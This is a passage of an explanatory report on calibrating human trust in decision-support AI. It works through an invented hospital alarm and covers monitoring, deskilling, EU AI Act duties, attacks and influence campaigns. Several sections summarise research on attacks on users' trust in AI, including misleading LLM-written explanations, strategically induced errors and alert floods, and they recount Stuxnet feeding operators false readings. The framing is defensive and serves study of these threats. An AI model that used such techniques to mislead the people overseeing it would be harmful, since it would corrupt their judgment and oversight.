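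1. **Log the first decision, the advice and the final decision.** On a random one in ten of the four-hourly rounds, the nurse records her own view before the routine score appears, as suggested earlier. The software also logs how long she takes to decide.
2. **Plant known cases.** Airport security does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. On a ward, a fake warning about a real patient could draw a nurse away from someone who needs her, so the planted cases should be old records on a practice screen.
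3. **Review overrides and acceptances.** If the hospital reviews only the warnings that nurses rejected, it will find under-reliance and miss over-reliance. It will also teach nurses that agreeing is safer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that experts may already see agreement as less risky than having to defend an override that turns out to be a mistake.
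4. **Decide in advance which results will trigger action, and who will act.** Otherwise, people can explain away each bad month.

Suppose the hospital wants 20 planted cases a month in which the nurse is right at first and the alarm is wrong. In the invented study, nurses were right at first in 30 of the 40 cases with wrong advice, so the hospital needs to plant about 27 cases with wrong advice to get 20. To keep the alarm right 80% of the time, it must add 108 cases with right advice, for a total of 135 a month, or between four and five per nurse.

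Nurses in that study gave up a right answer in 40% of these disagreements, so the hospital should expect 8 out of 20. If it investigates any month with 13 or more, it has about a 2% chance of a false alarm each month and a 22% chance of at least one over a year. If the true rate rises to 60%, the hospital has a 42% chance of noticing in any given month and an 80% chance within three months. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

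| Signal | Invented trigger | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses give up right answers for wrong advice | 13 of 20 planted cases | Whether they still look at patients before deciding |
| Nurses keep wrong answers despite right advice | 20 of 34 planted cases | Whether the alarm recently made a visible mistake |
| Nurses decide much faster | Median time falls by half | Staffing, then the planted cases |
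| The vendor updates the model | Every update | A silent run before nurses see the new scores |

A falling override rate alone is hard to interpret, because the alarm may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking. The planted cases help distinguish between the two, because the advice in them doesn't change.

### When the truth comes late or never

The hospital can score a 24-hour prediction the next day. Other systems make predictions that take months to verify, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Planted cases are useful for these systems because their answers are already known. Decision times and override rates also give early signs of change, though they can't show whether the change is for the better.

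Sometimes the hospital learns whether a warning was correct only in certain cases. Suppose the alarm gives 100 warnings in a month. Nurses act on 60 and find 10 patients deteriorating. They dismiss the other 40, and one of those patients collapses. The record shows one wrong dismissal, but nobody examined most of the other dismissed patients in time to know whether they were deteriorating. If a second nurse promptly checks a random 10 of the 40 and finds one deteriorating, the better estimate is four wrong dismissals. With only ten checks, the real number could be as high as 18, so the hospital should combine results from several months.

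In other cases, no one learns whether the alarm was right, as when a patient stays stable after treatment. Two doctors can review the patient's record without seeing the alarm's score, and how often they disagree indicates how far to trust their judgments.

The hospital can also compare rates across many patients without knowing whether the doctor was right in each case. Nobody knows which growths a doctor missed during a colonoscopy, but if the doctor starts finding growths in a smaller share of similar patients, the doctor is probably missing more.

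### What happens after a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 experiments, described earlier, started much of the research on how people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Malamas and Koutras found a similar reaction among participants who met misleading recommendations early. These participants lost trust sharply, kept checking by hand, and often overrode the system even after it had improved. Serious failures changed people's behaviour more than gradual improvement did. However, Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met an early error. Perhaps only some noticed it, in which case the sceptics may have been more careful from the start.

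Some people go on relying on a system that has failed. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors and measured what people did next. Trust ratings fell modestly and reliance fell even less. Six studies from one database can't represent the whole field, but it is striking that only one tested how people respond to errors, because that is what a hospital most needs to predict.

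The difference may come from the kind of choice people had. Dietvorst's participants chose once between the model's forecasts and their own. A nurse who sees advice with every case has to actively reject it each time, so she may complain about the alarm and still follow it. No study has tested this explanation directly, but the possibility is a reason not to take complaints after a failure as proof that nurses have stopped relying on the alarm.

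### Apology, explanation and a demonstrated fix

Work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, cited by Fike and colleagues, suggests that repairing trust after a failure may take different measures from building it, such as an apology or an explanation. Users may also blame a failure on a temporary outside cause and so be slow to reduce their reliance. Fike and colleagues found that researchers seldom examine trust repair after an AI error, so there is little evidence about which measure works best for decision support.

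After an alarm fails, an apology gives nurses no evidence about whether it will fail again. If the apology raises trust, it does so without making the alarm more trustworthy. An explanation is more useful if nurses can act on it. Suppose the alarm missed a patient because a sensor had been disconnected for 40 minutes and the screen kept showing the last reading. A nurse who knows this can check the age of the readings.

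Demonstrating a fix provides evidence about performance. The hospital can replay the failed case on the old and new versions, then run the new version on other cases of the same kind, using the 3/*p* formula to decide how many. Gradual improvement seems to change minds slowly, so letting nurses watch a demonstration may work better than months of reliable operation, although this too needs testing.

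The closest evidence described so far is Srinivasan and Thomason's test of supporting explanations for people with low trust, but it did not involve repairing a faulty system.

A hospital can harm patients by restoring nurses' trust in an alarm before fixing it. Suppose a bad update means that the invented alarm catches only 10 of 20 deteriorations instead of 16. Wary nurses who check patients themselves find 6 of the other 10, for a total of 16. If managers reassure them before engineers fix the fault, the nurses may go back to assuming that patients are stable when the alarm is silent. They might then find only 2 of the 10, for a total of 12, and four more patients would not get a timely response.

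The hospital should therefore restrict or switch off the alarm first, then fix it, test it and tell nurses the results. It should address lasting refusal only after these steps. Planted cases in which the alarm's advice is right will show whether some nurses still reject everything. Talking with those nurses about the original failure may help them more than another general assurance.

### Whether doctors lose skill

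People may also get worse at the task without noticing, because the system usually compensates for their mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 that switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

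The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the doctors may not have lost any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or haste might explain the result. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in colonoscopies mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. They also note that detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest,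 which could be a return to average after an unusually good period. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

Another reason for caution is that even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the tool arrived. Loss of skill could explain this if it outweighed the tool's help, but a heavier workload or different patients would also lower the rates both with and without the tool. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

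A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

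| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect might be real but temporary. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the results of Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025). *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* covers 4,712 patients at one centre where only half of the rooms had AI. Unaided detection did not decline over three years, although ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

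The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss either, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Together, the studies suggest that a large, lasting loss is unlikely for this task, but they give hospitals good reason to measure unaided performance.

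On the invented ward, the first answers that nurses log on their rounds already provide that measure. Comparing 200 cases before with 200 after would detect a fall from 70% to 60% only a little more than half the time, so the hospital should keep collecting answers. It can also schedule regular shifts without the score to give nurses practice, but it can't assume this will work. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

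### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal, since knowing about an AI's miscalibrated confidence did not significantly improve people's results in Li and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue that the causes of automation bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. For example, a vendor can design a clear screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has.

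Deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. A hospital would have to:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
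- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

These duties support a monitoring routine but aren't enough for one. Automatic logs may record a warning and the nurse's response, but they won't contain her first opinion unless the software prompts her for it. Six months of logs may also be too little to show a slow change in reliance.

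Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If the ward alarm counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, the later date applies. A system already on the market by then generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital that buys an alarm now could therefore use it for years before the Act requires anyone there to monitor how nurses rely on it.

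## Protecting operators' trust from attack

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. An attacker could cause similar failures on purpose, perhaps just by misleading users, without breaking the system.

An attacker may want users to trust wrong output, such as a low score for a patient who is getting worse, or to abandon a system that works. Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, calls the results unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust. People who trust a compromised system keep making plans that depend on it, and its failure takes them by surprise. People who mistrust a sound system waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and may go back to slower manual work. Thompson wrote about military opponents and did not test these ideas by experiment.

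Unjustified mistrust can do harm even if every score is correct. In the invented study of 200 cases, the ward alarm raised the nurses' accuracy from 70% to 78.5%, so nurses who stopped using it would give about 17 more wrong answers. Defence is difficult because a measure that makes nurses suspicious of everything protects them from false output but also pushes them to give up on the alarm, which may be what an attacker wants.

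### Misleading explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied attacks in which the AI's answer is wrong and the attacker controls only the explanation shown with it. They asked 205 people to rate, from 1 to 7, their trust in 40 answers to exam-style questions. Ten answers were right and had honest explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations defending them.

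To measure the effect, Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap:

Gap = average trust with misleading explanations − average trust with honest explanations

A large positive gap is treated as a sign of vulnerability, but a gap of zero is already bad, because it means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones. People who could tell the two apart would trust the wrong answers much less, so their gap would be strongly negative.

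| Ratings | Honest explanation, right answer | Misleading explanation, wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Based mainly on the person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| All questions | 4.75 | 4.38 | −0.37 |

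The near-equal trust in the first row covers the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they based on the explanation. Across all questions, people trusted the wrong answers somewhat less than the right ones. On hard questions and medical topics, they trusted the wrong answers more, which is more worrying.

Misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. The ranking of particular combinations is less dependable because the design allows 126 of them, which would leave about 65 ratings for each. The most extreme results are probably partly due to chance.

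The experiment does not show how much a deliberate attack adds to the effect of an ordinary mistake. It compared wrong answers with right ones, both explained in the same range of styles, and a model that is wrong without being attacked might write much the same text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) mentions the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong predictions look right, which can happen without an attacker. Fan and colleagues also measured stated trust instead of decisions, and their participants were not professionals working in their own field.

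Trust fell only slowly with repeated exposure. The average rating dropped from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 towards the end, and the fitted trend was a smaller drop of about 0.2 points over 40 questions. A misleading explanation had no measurable effect on trust in the next answer. After a session in which three quarters of the answers were wrong, 62% of participants reported the same general trust in AI as before, 24% reported less and 14% reported more. Participants apparently got no feedback on which answers were wrong, which may explain much of why their trust changed so little.

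Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to nearly 2 after people detected ten attacks in a row. But they counted any rating of 3 or below as a detection, so the people with ten detections in a row may mostly be those who give low ratings to everything.

One possible defence is to show arguments against an AI's answer as well as for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with science problems that participants could not easily solve themselves. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who saw only arguments for the answer accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% and about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

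This defence also assumes that the attacker doesn't write both sides of the argument. An attacker who controls the text could add a weak counter-argument to make the explanation look fairer. Fan and colleagues suggest having separate software check every citation and figure and label those it can't verify, though they have not tested this. The labels would also need testing for false alarms, because a true claim that the software couldn't verify would look suspicious.

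### Errors meant to drive users away

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, a 2023 paper by Lu, Li and colleagues, reports an early experiment on attacks meant to lower people's trust in an AI. The researchers analysed data from 225 people who identified birds in photos with help from an AI that was normally 96% accurate. Everyone answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five photos so that the AI would misidentify the bird. They then measured how people used the AI in ten further tasks, where it was always right.

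The experiment placed the AI's errors either on random photos or on photos that people tend to feel sure about, and the wrong answer was either a random species or the one the AI rated least similar to the bird in the photo. Errors on photos that people felt sure about reduced later agreement with the AI more than errors on random photos did. The kind of wrong answer made no clear difference, perhaps because the species a model rates least similar may not be the one that looks least similar to a person.

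Timing had a small effect on agreement, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Its effects on stated trust and on how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it could both be due to chance. Switching is the better measure of influence. Every group saw five induced errors, so the experiment also can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall.

The finding still makes sense, since people can only notice an error when they know the right answer. It also suggests that if an alarm that normally handles easy cases well suddenly gets several of them wrong, a hospital should investigate before concluding that the model is poor.

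Later work has relied mostly on theory and simulation. In *Position*, a 2025 paper on human factors in attacks on AI, Fan, Zhang and Yuan searched a list of 9,275 papers about deceiving AI models with altered inputs and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people using those models. They argue that obvious attacks lose their effect because people who notice errors stop relying on the system. In their simulation, more frequent attacks were not always more effective.

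That is reassuring only if the attacker wants people to believe false output. An attacker who wants people to abandon the system has succeeded once they stop relying on it. The simulation's main settings also hide the harm this does, because the simulated people were right 90% of the time and the AI only 80%, so they did better without it. On the invented ward, the AI is right more often than the people, so they would do worse without it.

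Thompson points out that mistrust of a sound system is hard to sustain while people regularly see it work. A hospital can therefore show nurses an alarm's recent record, including its correct warnings, so they can weigh a few glaring errors against the rest.

### Stuxnet and the control room at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin at high speed. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), the United States and Israel developed it. The plant's operators had to judge the machines mostly from instrument readings, the same problem a nurse faces in front of a screen, although the plant's control system was not an AI adviser.

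Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two separate attacks. The earlier, more complex one interfered with the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure, and the later one changed their rotor speed. Sanger's sources said that the software spent weeks recording normal operation, then sent normal signals to the control room during the attack, so the operators saw a healthy plant while machines failed.

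The failures also had an innocent explanation. Langner describes the centrifuges as an obsolete design that Iran had never managed to run reliably, so breakdowns were nothing new. An official told Sanger that the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

Stuxnet's makers may also have wanted to destroy the operators' confidence in themselves and their equipment. Sanger quotes a participant who said the intent was to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* quotes a similar judgment by Langner, who thought the attackers meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make the Iranians' control systems "appear beyond their understanding".

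Together, these two sources are weaker than they look. Sanger's officials were anonymous, and people who took part in a secret operation may want to present its side effects as intended. Sanger repeated the remark in an interview reported in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), but this added no new evidence. Langner worked from the code, which can show that the attackers hid the damage and chose gradual wear over sudden destruction. But any saboteur who wanted to continue for years would do the same, whatever the operators felt. Langner's analysis also appeared a year after Sanger's report, so it may not be independent.

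There is somewhat better evidence that confidence suffered. Sanger reports talk within the International Atomic Energy Agency that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The agency's cameras showed that staff had removed centrifuges that had seemed to work well. Officials said that the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 machines to look for sabotage when a few failed, and that they fired people.

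*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, quotes an Iranian official, Salehi, who gave a different account and credited vigilance with catching the virus. Iran had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the other side had a reason to exaggerate it. Langner cautions that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes. It is therefore plausible that Stuxnet's makers wanted to shake the operators' confidence, but their wish to damage centrifuges undetected would explain most of what they did.

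If Sanger's account is right, the operators suffered both kinds of misplaced trust. They believed false readings, and later they took apart sound machines.

Later attackers made less effort to hide. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which operators lost control of their computers and watched the attackers move the cursors and cut power to more than 230,000 customers. In 2023, attackers put hostile messages on control screens at American water systems, often after getting in with default passwords. The paper interprets both as attacks on operators' confidence. That interpretation fits the water systems well, but in Ukraine, causing a blackout would have been a sufficient motive.

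### Attacks that exhaust attention

An attacker can also overload users with work. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) calls one version of this a dual denial of decision attack, because it uses up both the computer's resources and people's attention. The attacker tampers with the inputs to lower the system's confidence, so the system passes case after case to a person. At an airport, for example, automatic passport gates might send so many travellers to border officers that nobody is left to watch other areas.

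The article is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the effect of a simpler flood, made of false warnings, is easy to calculate for the invented ward. With 30 patients, the original rule gives about three false warnings a day and one true warning every two days. Suppose an attack adds 40 false warnings a day. If each takes five minutes to check, nurses spend an extra three hours and 20 minutes a day checking them. The share of warnings that are true falls from 14% to about 1%, and nurses who notice this will reasonably start to ignore them. They may keep ignoring warnings after the flood ends, even though the alarm is as accurate as it was before.

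Tag and colleagues expect uncertain output to damage trust in a similar way. Some users will keep relying on a system that has become unreliable, and others will stop using it and lose its benefits. In a hospital, a doctor may also order unnecessary tests because the system's output appears less certain than usual.

As a defence, Tag and colleagues propose monitoring people's workload as well as the computer's, and mixing in questions with known answers to check whether people are still paying attention. The planted cases described earlier would provide this check. Tag and colleagues also suggest measuring strain with wearable sensors and suppressing interruptions when staff are overloaded.

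Nurses may well object to a hospital tracking their stress, and counting the warnings each nurse receives per hour would be simpler. Suppressing interruptions automatically is also risky on a ward, because a flood of false warnings could lead the system to suppress true ones. It would be safer to group repeated warnings about the same patient, let the most severe ones through and call in more staff.

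### Defences that can themselves cause distrust

The following defences are practical suggestions based on the cases above. No experiment described here tested them on operators under attack, and the figures for the ward are invented.

Nurses have an independent channel in the measurements they take by hand on their rounds. These don't depend on the alarm's sensors, network or software, so an attacker who controls the screen can't change them. The people with radios at Natanz served the same purpose.

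Working sensors sometimes disagree with nurses' measurements, and these mismatches could be mistaken for an attack. If nurses check one sensor reading for each of 30 patients on six rounds a day, they make 180 comparisons. If working sensors differ from the nurse's measurement by more than the permitted margin 5% of the time, nurses will see about nine mismatches a day without any attack. The hospital should tell nurses this number in advance and investigate only when mismatches become much more common or all go in the same direction.

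A sensor can digitally sign each reading with a secret key, which lets the receiver check which device sent it and whether anyone has changed it. If the signature also covers the time, an attacker can't pass off an old recording as a new reading. But as Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out, a compromised sensor can put a valid signature on a false reading.

Signatures can mislead nurses. A sensor with an expired key or a wrong clock may send good readings that fail the check, and a nurse who sees "unverified" beside them may conclude that they are wrong. Nurses may also mistake "verified" for "accurate". It is better to send the details to technicians and tell nurses only what to do, for example "Measure oxygen by hand".

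**Rehearsed manual work.** Practice can prepare a ward to manage without the alarm for a day, so that it has less to lose from either kind of attack. But if nurses practise for an attack every month, they may come to think that attacks are common, so the hospital should tell them how many real ones there have been. It should also keep exercises on the practice screen, like the planted cases, so that nurses don't learn to expect false readings on the real screen.

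**A rule for switching off.** Staff under pressure may switch off too late or, like the engineers who reportedly shut down 164 machines because a few had failed, much too readily. The hospital can work out a threshold beforehand from the harm in each situation:

| State of the ward | Missed deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|
| Alarm on and sound | 4 |
| Alarm off, nurses well rehearsed | 6 |
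| Alarm off, nurses out of practice | 8 |
| Alarm on, compromised and still trusted | 14 |

Switching off does less harm than leaving the alarm on if the probability of a compromise is above this threshold:

Threshold = (misses when off − misses when sound) / (misses when compromised − misses when sound)

The threshold is (8 − 4)/(14 − 4), or 40%, for nurses who are out of practice. It is 20% for well-rehearsed nurses, so rehearsal lets a hospital act on weaker evidence.

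A single warning sign will rarely be enough. Suppose an attack is under way on one day in 1,000, and that a burst of failed signatures occurs on 90% of days with an attack and 2% of other days. On a day with such a burst, the probability of an attack is only about 4%. If a second, independent sign with the same rates appears that day, such as a jump in mismatches with hand measurements, the probability rises to about 67%. The hospital should therefore investigate after one sign and switch off after two. Two signs that a single network fault could cause count as little more than one.

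An attacker who wants the ward to abandon a reliable alarm could try to trigger this rule by faking the signs, so at least one sign should come from a check that nobody can reach through the network. While engineers investigate, nurses can also keep responding to warnings but stop treating silence as evidence that patients are well. This means more rounds, but the ward still gets the true warnings.

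Every shutdown also gives nurses a reason to distrust the alarm, even if the suspicion of an attack proves wrong. The rule should therefore name who decides when to switch the alarm back on. As after any other failure, the hospital should test the alarm before switching it back on and tell nurses the results, even if the investigation found nothing.

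## Responding to campaigns that exploit public confusion

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to change public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The people who run one don't need access to the system they want others to distrust. If they spread a false story that hackers have got into a ward alarm, a nurse can compare the alarm's readings with her own, but a patient's daughter can't, so the story alone may destroy her trust.

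### Why people are easily confused about AI

Few people can check claims about AI systems, and some don't know when they are dealing with one. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about AI at the doctor's office. Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that respondents were unsure whether their own care involved AI and wanted to know if it did.

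Failures are also much more memorable than successes. If the invented alarm catches 16 of 20 deteriorations, the families of those 16 patients may never learn that it alerted the nurse, but the family of a patient it missed may well talk to a reporter.

The name "AI" adds to the confusion because it covers products that have little in common. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and only 1% anything medical. A patient who hears that the ward uses AI will therefore probably not picture a program that scores vital signs. News of a leak at a chatbot company could make that patient distrust the ward's alarm, even though the chatbot and the alarm share no software or data.

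General trust in AI is low. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% of over 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the United States, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of people trusted AI little or not at all. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. About two thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

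These surveys can't show whether people trust AI too little, because AI has no single level of trustworthiness to compare their trust with. But they do suggest which rumours people will find easy to believe. A false report of a data breach, for example, fits what most Americans already expect.

### Trust in people and trust in institutions

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in someone you know, such as a friend you ask to carry a parcel across town. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably, as when you hand the parcel to the post office. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technology support social trust.

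Schneier argues that people often mistake companies, which are services, for friends. He expects them to make the same mistake with AI, especially with systems that talk.

Patients on the hypothetical ward may know and like their nurse, but to trust the alarm they have to trust the hospital that tested it and the regulator that allowed it. CHAI, a coalition that works on AI in health care, found in a patient survey that people worried less about the technology than about who is accountable for it and who monitors its decisions. A hospital can answer those questions without explaining how the model works.

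Schneier also predicts that people won't trust a system, however accurate, if nobody can guarantee that it hasn't been hacked. Yet he says in the same article that people will use and trust untrustworthy AI systems. A survey for The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) provides some support for the second prediction. In it, 42% of adults were open to AI in health care, down from 52% in 2024, but 51% had relied on it for important health decisions without consulting a professional.

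### OpenAI's report of June 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and says both probably originated in China.

OpenAI calls the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary people's electricity bills. For one comic strip, they used a regional newspaper's reporting on electricity prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. Much of the material came from honest reporting, so the operators mainly deceived people about who was speaking.

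The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to a network on X whose accounts had claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been stolen, with bad consequences for their lives. OpenAI says these claims were entirely false. They are the part of the report most relevant to decision support, because they concern whether an AI system is safe to use.

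The evidence for who was responsible is stronger for some conclusions than for others:

| Conclusion | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups worked from China | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, and VPNs, which hide a user's location | People elsewhere may use both |
| The first group worked for a private company with provincial government clients | Internal work reports that the users edited with ChatGPT are consistent with this | Outsiders can't inspect the full reports |
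| The second group served Chinese state interests | Police-related terms, requests for pro-China content and one user's mention of a "water army" of commenters | OpenAI could not establish who employed them |
| The data-theft accounts belonged to the second group's network | They reposted its material, and accounts from both quoted the same unrelated post within hours | None appeared to post text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had only public behaviour to go on |

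Neither campaign seems to have achieved much. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign beyond the operation's own activity. It put the second campaign in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of how far an operation spreads, because it stayed on one platform and most posts got little or no response. No genuine account with a large following appeared to repeat the data-theft claims.

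OpenAI published this report and was also a target of the campaigns. It needs data centres, and it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with China. These interests are a reason for caution about claims nobody else can check, including OpenAI's flat denial that data was stolen, for which the report gives no technical evidence. The finding that the campaigns had little effect is easier to believe, because a company trying to exaggerate the threat would have little reason to publish it.

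### Counting posts and measuring effects

A month later, Alethea, a company that sells analysis of such threats, published a broader study, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). It counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June 2026, about four a day. It also described covert activity. A Russian operation invented an earthquake prediction for a data centre site in Armenia and put it on a fake copy of a technology news site. Facebook groups run from Bangladesh, with names like "Life in Oklahoma", shared AI-generated images attacking data centres.

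Four mentions a day across three countries' state media isn't obviously a lot for such a prominent subject. Alethea gives no comparison with other topics or with the ordinary press, and a count of mentions doesn't measure readership. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated, reposted or reframed work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", although it had warned that the activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects.

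The New York Times covered the study on 9 July under the headline "China, Russia and Others Seek to Inflame Debate Over A.I. Data Centers". Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers* quotes the article's opening paragraphs, which say that the effect on public opinion "remains to be seen". A reader who saw only the headline would have missed that caveat. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that China's embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless.

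In August, X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 (0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) gave the correct numbers, but they don't support its headline. Renée DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, complains that politicians were already inflating the 200 accounts to 200,000. She adds that a Clemson University researcher who reconstructed part of the network found that it had essentially no audience.

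DiResta used to analyse such operations at Stanford, and her rule is that evidence of effort does not show impact. In 2022, her group examined six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes.

Some operations reach many people. CSMaP's *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* describes three Facebook networks that did so partly because unconnected accounts reshared their posts. But reaching people doesn't show that a campaign persuaded them. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which introduced the scale that OpenAI used, notes that the traditional way to measure influence on opinion is to poll people before, during and after a campaign. None of the investigations of data-centre campaigns described here included such polling.

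There is good evidence that covert operators have tried to turn Americans against AI infrastructure, and some evidence that they tried to make a chatbot look unsafe. There is little evidence that such campaigns have had large effects on trust in decision-support systems. Openness to AI in health care fell by ten points in two years, but bad experiences or news of real failures could explain the drop without any foreign campaign.

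### Honest critics and manufactured distrust

Andy Lee Roth (2026), in *Whose AI?*, objects that reports of foreign influence can be used to discredit honest critics. People with valid concerns may keep quiet for fear of being called foreign agents, and those who speak up may be accused of serving foreign interests with their criticism. He adds that Alethea studied only data centres, so its findings do not cover other criticism of AI, such as the complaint that it perpetuates inequality.

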